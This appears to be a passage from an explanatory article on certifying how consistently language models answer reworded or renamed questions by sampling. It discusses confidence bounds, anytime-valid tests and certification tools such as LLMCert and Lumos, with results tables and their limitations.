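The method missed some conflicts and may have counted others that weren't real. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues recorded only whether an answer was correct, incorrect or missing, so they counted two different wrong answers as agreement. Some of the rewordings also changed the question's meaning. If each rewording had an independent 4 percent chance of doing so, about a third of questions with ten rewordings would have at least one faulty version, and a different answer to that version might be right. Faghih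 and colleagues report that stricter checks with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, so faulty rewordings probably don't explain most of the conflicts. None of the 13 models is from 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with accuracy under different valid phrasings spanning 74.7 percentage points on average across eight models and three benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with average shifts of less than five points unless the span compares the most favorable wording of each problem with the least favorable. Such a comparison is much more informative about the worst case than about what a typical user would see. The paper also found that rewording loses more correct answers than it gains. This is partly to be expected of any model that starts with more right answers than wrong ones, because more of its answers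 can change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Familiar wording may also help models that saw the benchmark in training. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models averaged 61.5 percent on original questions, 56.4 percent on paraphrases, and 54.5 percent on versions that referred to things indirectly. Qwen3-235B scored highest on the original questions, at 83.3 percent, but lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

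Consistency alone doesn't show that a model understands the questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency under paraphrase for larger models, but −0.51 for smaller ones. Some of the weaker models consistently gave the same wrong answers to paraphrased questions.

### Three hundred rewordings

Since nobody can list all paraphrases of a question, a guarantee has to cover something narrower. One option is to choose a single program, called the generator, that writes rewordings, and bound how often its rewordings change the answer.

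Suppose a model picks Ana when asked "Who should get the job?" A tester draws 300 independent rewordings from the generator, and the model picks Ana every time. Let p be the probability that a rewording changes the answer. The chance of seeing no change in 300 draws is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a test of 300 sampled paraphrases finds no failures, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would end without a failure. With one failure, the upper bound would be about 1.6 percent.

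Under sampling, equivariance is no harder to certify than stability. The same calculation works if the tester also swaps the names in the files, then swaps the name in each answer back before comparing. A mismatch counts as a failure, and 300 draws without one give the same bound with the same number of model calls.

The tester has to sample from the same distribution that the claim covers. Testing 300 rewordings of one question gives no bound for other questions. If the tester instead draws 300 questions and rewords each once, the bound covers the average over questions, and the test can miss a question that fails under every rewording if it is rare enough.

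The bound also requires the draws to be independent. If a language model writes all 300 rewordings in a single reply, they depend on one another because the model tends to avoid repeating itself. Separate calls solve this, but a generator with little randomness may keep returning the same 20 sentences. The bound is then still valid, but it covers little more than those 20.

In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that their lower bound on the success rate stays valid even if the tester watches the results and stops at any time. After t draws without a failure, the bound is η^(1/t), where η is the allowed error probability. This equals 0.990 for η = 0.05 and t = 300. Repeatedly checking results usually invalidates a statistical test, because each check adds a chance of error. Here a single failure sets the bound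 to zero, so the bound can be too high only during an unbroken run of successes. A longer run of successes must begin with the shorter ones, so later checks add no further chance of error.

They recommend searching for failures first, then computing the bound from a fresh sample of rewordings. The search can use any method that finds failures well, and the bound stays statistically valid because the sample is fresh.

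#### Rare failures

Sampling becomes expensive when failures must be rare. These are the numbers of draws without a failure that a tester needs for 95 percent confidence:

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra draws. For a limit of 1 in 100, reaching 99.9 percent confidence instead of 95 takes only 688 draws in total. But a system that answers a million questions a day could meet that limit and still give 10,000 people each day a different answer because of how they worded their question.

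Sampling can't distinguish a very rare failure from an impossible one. The upper bound on the failure rate stays above zero however many draws succeed. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test finds no harmful answers, the standard method gives a lower bound of zero on their probability.

#### People who choose their words

The bound assumes that rewordings come from the generator at random. A job applicant can instead keep trying new versions of a letter until the model selects that applicant. If 1 percent of rewordings change the answer, 1,000 independent attempts have a 99.996 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

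Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its certificates cover deliberate changes because a theorem limits how much the vote can change for nearby inputs. No such theorem exists for sampled paraphrases, so the network could give any answer to the untested ones.

#### Other generators

Real users don't write like the paraphrase generator, but testing several generators helps. Wang and colleagues show that the lowest of the generators' bounds holds for all of them at the original confidence level. The lowest bound can be too high only if the worst generator's own bound is too high, so using more generators doesn't increase the probability of error.

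They also prove that if the users' rewordings are within total variation distance r of the tested generators or a mixture of them, the guaranteed success rate falls by at most r. For example, if a tenth of users write in ways that no tested generator does, r is at least 0.1 and a guarantee of 99 percent drops to 89 percent or less. The test doesn't measure r. That requires a separate argument about how closely the generators resemble the users, which is hard to make for questions nobody has asked yet.

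### Certifying language models by sampling

Several projects apply this kind of bound to whole language models. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) introduces LLMCert-C, originally called QuaCer-C, which bounds the probability that a model answers correctly. The paper argues that a yes-or-no certificate is pointless for a language model, since people can easily construct inputs on which the model fails.

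The questions come from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each item has a short text and a list of alternative names. The program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a question that takes several steps to answer, such as which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for people with another. It chooses names and question templates at random and adds the texts that contain the answer. In the harder version, it also shuffles these texts and adds distractors, texts about related but wrong items. The model answers 250 questions, and the program computes a 95 percent confidence interval from the answers.

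These are average intervals for 50 starting points in Wikidata5m, a graph of general knowledge:

| Model | Ordinary texts | Shuffled texts with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 50–63% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 30–41% | 22–33% |

Shuffling and distractors shouldn't change the answer, so the drop between the columns shows a lack of stability. For the first three models, the intervals in the two columns don't overlap. All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Each certificate has a 5 percent chance of error, so up to two or three of the 50 behind each average may be wrong. A version published in 2026, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, keeps the same approach.

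LLMCert-B compares answers to two or more prompts, so it certifies a relational property. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) used prompts that were identical except for a demographic group, such as a man or a woman in the same profession. A sample counts as a success if a separate bias-detection program finds no bias in the differences between the answers.

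Each certificate used 50 samples. Even if all 50 succeed, the confidence interval is 93 to 100 percent, and several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged those bounds in one of the settings. Such a certificate can't distinguish a model that never shows bias from one that shows it in 5 percent of cases.

The detector's mistakes matter more than the small samples. It agreed with people in 76 percent of cases, but the certificate treats all its judgments as correct. Suppose it misses half of the biased answers. A limit of 7 percent on the failures it detects then becomes a limit of 14 percent on actual failures, and more samples would not reveal the difference. Refusals are another weakness, because a model that declines to answer either prompt counts as unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues note that several models' successes included such refusals.

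Certificates for paraphrases depend on two such judgments, because someone also has to decide which rewordings keep the meaning. If the judge rejects unusual but valid rewordings, the test leaves out the ones most likely to make the model fail, and the bound is too optimistic. If the judge accepts rewordings that change the meaning, the test counts a correct change of answer as a failure and an answer that wrongly stays the same as a success.

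*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such tests. A Lumos program specifies how to draw prompts, which outputs to compare and which judge to use, then runs the model and computes the bounds. Because the choice of generator is explicit in the program, other people can inspect and object to it. The language can express both earlier kinds of certificate, including comparisons between several runs. The judge remains an outside component, and Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on its accuracy.

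Their strongest results are for common failures. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 percent of the time for right turns in rain. Sampling can quickly show that a failure is this common, but showing that a failure almost never happens takes thousands or millions of samples.

*Lumos* goes too far in claiming that statistical certification of this kind offers the strongest attainable guarantees for language models in real use. A program that replaces each name with a number before the model processes the input gives any deterministic model an exact guarantee under renaming, without sampling. The claim is much more plausible for paraphrases, since nobody has a rule that such a program could apply to them.
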